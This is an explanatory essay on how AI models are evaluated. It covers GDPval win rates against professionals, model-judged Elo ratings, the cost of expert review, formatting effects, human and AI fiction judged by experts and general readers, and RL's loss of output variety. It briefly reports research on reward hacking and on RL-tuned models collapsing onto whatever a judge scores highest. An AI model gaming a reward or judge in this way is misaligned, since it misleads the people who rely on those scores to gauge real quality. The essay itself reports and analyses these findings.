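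The automated grader agreed less with the experts on outputs from OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because it favored models related to it. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some of which needed internet access. OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for experts.

### From half the comparisons to most of them

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, with deliverables that won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI didn't say whether people or a model had graded the newer comparisons.

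Counting ties along with wins is a generous measure. If a tenth of comparisons are ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals will score 55%, not 50%. Epoch AI points out that the public leaderboard also reports wins alone. A model that tied every time would score 100% on wins and ties combined but 0% on wins alone.

Beating the professionals also doesn't mean a model can do their jobs. GDPval's requests explain the task in full, and the model can't ask questions or talk to a client. When the researchers cut the requests to an average of 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse.

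### The ceiling of comparison with a human

As models improve, comparing each one with a professional's work becomes a less sensitive way to tell which model is better. Suppose model A beats the professional 95% of the time and model B does so 98% of the time. On 220 tasks, with one comparison each, B would win about seven more comparisons than A. That difference is 1.7 standard errors and could easily be chance. The odds of beating the professional are 19 to 1 for A and 49 to 1 for B, so under the Bradley–Terry model that Arena uses, B should beat A with odds of 49 to 19, or 72% of the time. If evaluators compared A and B directly on the same 220 tasks, B's expected win rate would be more than six standard errors above 50%.

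Grader errors can impose a lower ceiling. If there are no ties and each expert independently picks the worse deliverable with probability ε, two experts agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Agreement of 71% implies that ε is about 18%, so a model whose work was always better would win only about 82% of the votes. The real ceiling is probably higher, because experts should make fewer mistakes when one deliverable is clearly better. Still, the difference between 83.0% and 84.9% is very weak evidence of which model does better work.

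Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated the problem and suggested replacing the human deliverables with those of increasingly strong models. OpenAI's reporting has moved in this direction. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists scores from GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis that compares models with each other, and gives no win rate against professionals. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of that model gave no GDPval score.

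### Versions that a model judges

GDPval-AA uses the 220 public tasks and gives each model a command line and a web browser. Model judges, not people, then compare pairs of deliverables without being told which model made each one, and Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings like Arena's. The first version used only Gemini 3 Pro as a judge, but the current one uses a panel, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

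In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) set the ratings for version 2 relative to a human baseline, but version 2.1 instead fixes the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points. Its ratings therefore no longer show directly how models compare with professionals. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The three are effectively tied, because the margins of error are about 26 points each and a 10-point lead on the usual Elo scale means winning 51% of comparisons.

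A GDPval-AA rating and a GDPval win rate therefore measure different things. The rating depends on what model judges prefer and on which other models are compared. The top-rated model could still produce work that no employer would accept.

Another way to avoid the ceiling is to set harder tasks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) is a benchmark on which the best model scores only 12%. It covers fields such as chip design, finance and law, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. Kan and colleagues expect AI revenue to come mainly from the fields that profit most from the strongest models, and think a benchmark should concentrate on those. GDPx can distinguish between strong models that GDPval cannot, but it isn't meant to represent the whole economy.

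Evaluators can also look at what happens when people use the models. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar examined business users' requests to its largest reasoning models. Departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to increase their use of these models faster. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 departments. With so few departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship. A department may also adopt a model because its competitors have, so greater use doesn't necessarily mean better work. More direct evidence of quality would be how often a client accepts a report without changes, or how many errors turn up later.

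### What a comparison costs, and what an error costs

Expert grading is slow and expensive. An expert's first review of a GDPval task took 109 minutes on average, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86, or about $47 an hour. At that rate, 1,980 one-hour comparisons would cost more than $90,000 for one model. The true cost is probably higher, because the calculation uses median wages and the graders were unusually experienced.

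Review also uses up most of the time that a model saves. GPT-5 produced a deliverable about 90 times as fast as a professional and at 1/474 of the cost. But suppose that a professional reviews the model's work and redoes the task from scratch whenever it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's time, R the review time, H the professional's time for the whole task, and w the probability that the model's work is good enough. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109, H was 404, and the researchers used its win rate of 39% for w. The total is 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as doing the task without the model. Even if GPT-5's work had always been good enough, reviewing it would have limited the speedup to about 3.6.

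Skipping the review would save far more, but some mistakes are very expensive. To find out how bad GPT-5's failures were, the researchers had other experts rate a sample of the deliverables that had lost to the human's. The experts most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In 23% of ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. About 26% of ratings called it unfit for use, and another 3% called it catastrophic, meaning it would be harmful or dangerously wrong, like a false diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

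If GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons and 3% of those losses were catastrophic, then just under 2% of all its deliverables were catastrophic. Using them without review would save about $360 per task, but catastrophic errors costing an average of about $20,000 each would cancel that saving, even if all the other bad deliverables did no harm. A win rate doesn't measure this risk, because it counts a dangerous report and a slightly dull one as the same loss. The 2% estimate may also be too low, because the researchers didn't rate the deliverables that won, and an expert impressed by a well-presented report could have missed a serious error in it.

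One remedy is to check for serious errors separately. Artificial Analysis does this in its version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey. Judges compare each deliverable with the task's source documents, and one important fabrication sets the score for that task to zero, even if the work meets every criterion in the rubric.

### How much formatting matters

Layout strongly affected GDPval's results. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, whereas Claude, Gemini and Grok lost mostly because they hadn't followed the instructions. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. The researchers gave GPT-5 a long prompt telling it, among other things, to convert its files to images and inspect them. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with very bad formatting fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

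Results also varied by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons for PowerPoint presentations, 46% for PDFs and 14% for plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. The plain-text tasks came from different occupations, so these figures don't show that appearance alone accounts for Claude's results. The researchers also ran Claude through its ordinary app so that it could use its tools for creating files.

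Formatting is part of professional work, and a client would be right to reject slides with text running off the page. But readers can't tell from a single verdict how much of a model's lead comes from sounder analysis. AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' test of long business projects, addresses this by having judges compare analysis and presentation separately. The score also has a third component, which comes from a rubric.

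### Fiction by models and trained writers

A client can eventually find out whether a financial forecast was right, but no later event shows whether a short story was good, so a story's evaluation depends on who reads it.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had models imitate the styles of 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Writers who had studied for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing did the same. Readers compared pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without being told which was which. They chose which was closer to the imitated author's style and which was better written. The 28 expert readers, who also had MFA training, and 516 general readers, who had been to college, made 10,920 judgments in total.

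In the first condition, the researchers prompted ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with instructions and examples. The experts strongly preferred the human excerpts, with odds ratios for the AI text of 0.16 on style and 0.13 on quality. General readers had no clear preference on style (1.06) and preferred the AI text on quality (1.82).

The odds ratios probably exaggerate how lopsided the choices were. They appear to divide the odds that readers chose an AI excerpt by the odds that they chose a human one. When each choice is between one AI excerpt and one human excerpt, this squares the ordinary odds. A ratio of 0.16 would then mean that experts chose the AI excerpt about 29% of the time, and a ratio of 1.82 would mean that general readers chose it about 57% of the time. The 57% figure fits the reported range of 50–62% for the different models.

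After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works, the experts switched to preferring the model's text. The odds ratios rose to 8.16 on style and 1.87 on quality, or roughly 74% and 58% of choices by the same conversion. General readers also preferred the fine-tuned model's text.

The model was trained with supervised fine-tuning, not RL, on the award-winning authors' own books. Its excerpts were compared with imitations by MFA-trained writers, not with those books, so this doesn't show that the model exceeded its training examples. The result shows that a model can imitate an author better than a trained writer can, at least for a page or two, but it doesn't cover plot or characters across a whole novel.

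### Why experts and general readers disagreed

The researchers attribute much of the experts' dislike of the prompted text to features typical of AI writing, such as frequent clichés. Fine-tuning removed most of these features. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. General readers may not have noticed or minded the clichés.

The experts also agreed with each other more than general readers did. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Experts reached 0.58 on style and 0.41 on quality, while general readers reached 0.10 and 0.08. Assuming readers chose each side equally often, two experts agreed on quality about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54% of the time.

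The researchers had expected general readers to disagree because their tastes differ. Inattention would also produce low agreement, but it can't be the whole explanation, since readers choosing at random would not have favored the AI text so consistently on quality.

Some people would treat the experts' verdict as the standard because experts have read more, can give reasons, and notice faults that others miss, just as maintainers find faults in code that passes its tests. On this view, a general reader who enjoys a cliché is making a mistake, like a chatbot user who votes for a confident wrong answer.

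The opposing view is that expert taste is one preference among several. Popularity can't make a wrong answer right, but a reader who enjoys a story hasn't made a factual mistake. Agreement among experts shows that they have a consistent taste, but it doesn't show that other readers should share it. The experts in this study had also trained in the same kind of program as the human writers, so their agreement could partly reflect a style that such programs teach.

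The choice of judges matters most when a developer turns their judgments into a reward. RL on general readers' votes would have favored the prompted AI text that experts rejected. An evaluator who reports the groups separately lets the stories' publishers or readers decide which group's judgments to use.

### Reinforcement learning for stories

Researchers have tried to train models to write fiction by RL without settling this question. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), Gurung and Lapata had a model read a summary of a novel so far and plan the next chapter. They rewarded each plan by how much it raised the probability that a language model assigned to the novel's real next chapter. Another model then wrote chapters from the plans. Readers preferred these chapters on almost every measure to chapters based on plans from an untrained model or one trained by imitation.

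This reward is useful mainly while the human text is better than the model's, as the published novelists' chapters were here. The same is true of word-overlap scoring in translation.

In *Writing-Zero* (Jia and colleagues, 2025), the model being trained writes several answers to a prompt, and a model judge compares them with one picked from the same group instead of with human text. The paper reports steady improvement and less reward hacking than with a reward model that scores each answer separately. The comparison answer improves along with the model, so the method has no ceiling like GDPval's, but it depends entirely on the judge's preferences.

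### When many good stories are the same story

Suppose 100 people ask a model for a story and it gives them all nearly the same one about a lighthouse keeper. Experts who each read only one copy can't detect the repetition, so they will give the model high marks if the story is good. Another model that wrote 100 different stories, each very slightly worse, would lose every comparison.

RL tuning encourages this. The average reward is highest when the model always gives its highest-scoring output, even if the next best is almost as good. A KL penalty, such as the one OpenAI used for summaries, only softens the effect. With penalty strength β, the ideal tuned model gives output y with probability proportional to

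π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability and r(y) is the reward. Take two stories that are equally likely at first, with rewards that differ by 0.1. If β is 0.05, as in the summarization experiment, the model will end up choosing the slightly better one 88% of the time.

To measure repetition, evaluators have to compare many outputs for the same prompt. They usually convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then average the similarity over all pairs. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) did this with prompts drawn from about 26,000 open-ended requests by real users. It reports that individual models repeat themselves and that models from different companies give strikingly similar answers. In its best-known example, models' metaphors about time fell into two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers.

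Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this. They reanalyzed the metaphors by several methods, including labeling what each response compared time to, and did not find two clusters. They also object that the original study used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline for similarity. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe, so much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same prompt, although some effect remains. They leave open whether the hivemind is real. Different people's answers to the same prompts would be a more useful baseline, since the worry is that models vary less than human writers do.

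The evidence that RL itself reduces variety is older and more direct. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk and colleagues compared imitation-trained and RL-tuned versions of the same models. The RL-tuned versions performed better on unfamiliar prompts but produced much less varied outputs for any one prompt. This resembles the loss of rare solutions in programming, but a programmer needs only one working solution, while a magazine that publishes fiction needs many different stories.

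Training can reduce this loss of variety. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung and colleagues (2025) tuned models directly on preferences and gave extra weight to good answers that differed from the others for the same prompt. Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, produced writing about as varied as a collection of human writing and close in quality to that of much larger models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting also reliably increased the measured variety, although *Artificial Hivemind* had concluded that the solution must come from training.

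Repetition may also explain part of the disagreement about taste. A phrase that seems fresh in one story becomes a cliché by the fiftieth, and people who read a lot of AI writing will tire of it first. An evaluator could test this by giving general readers 20 stories from the same model and asking again which writer they prefer. If they came to agree with the experts, the experts would have noticed sooner a fault that other readers also dislike. If they still preferred the model's stories, the two groups would want different things from fiction.
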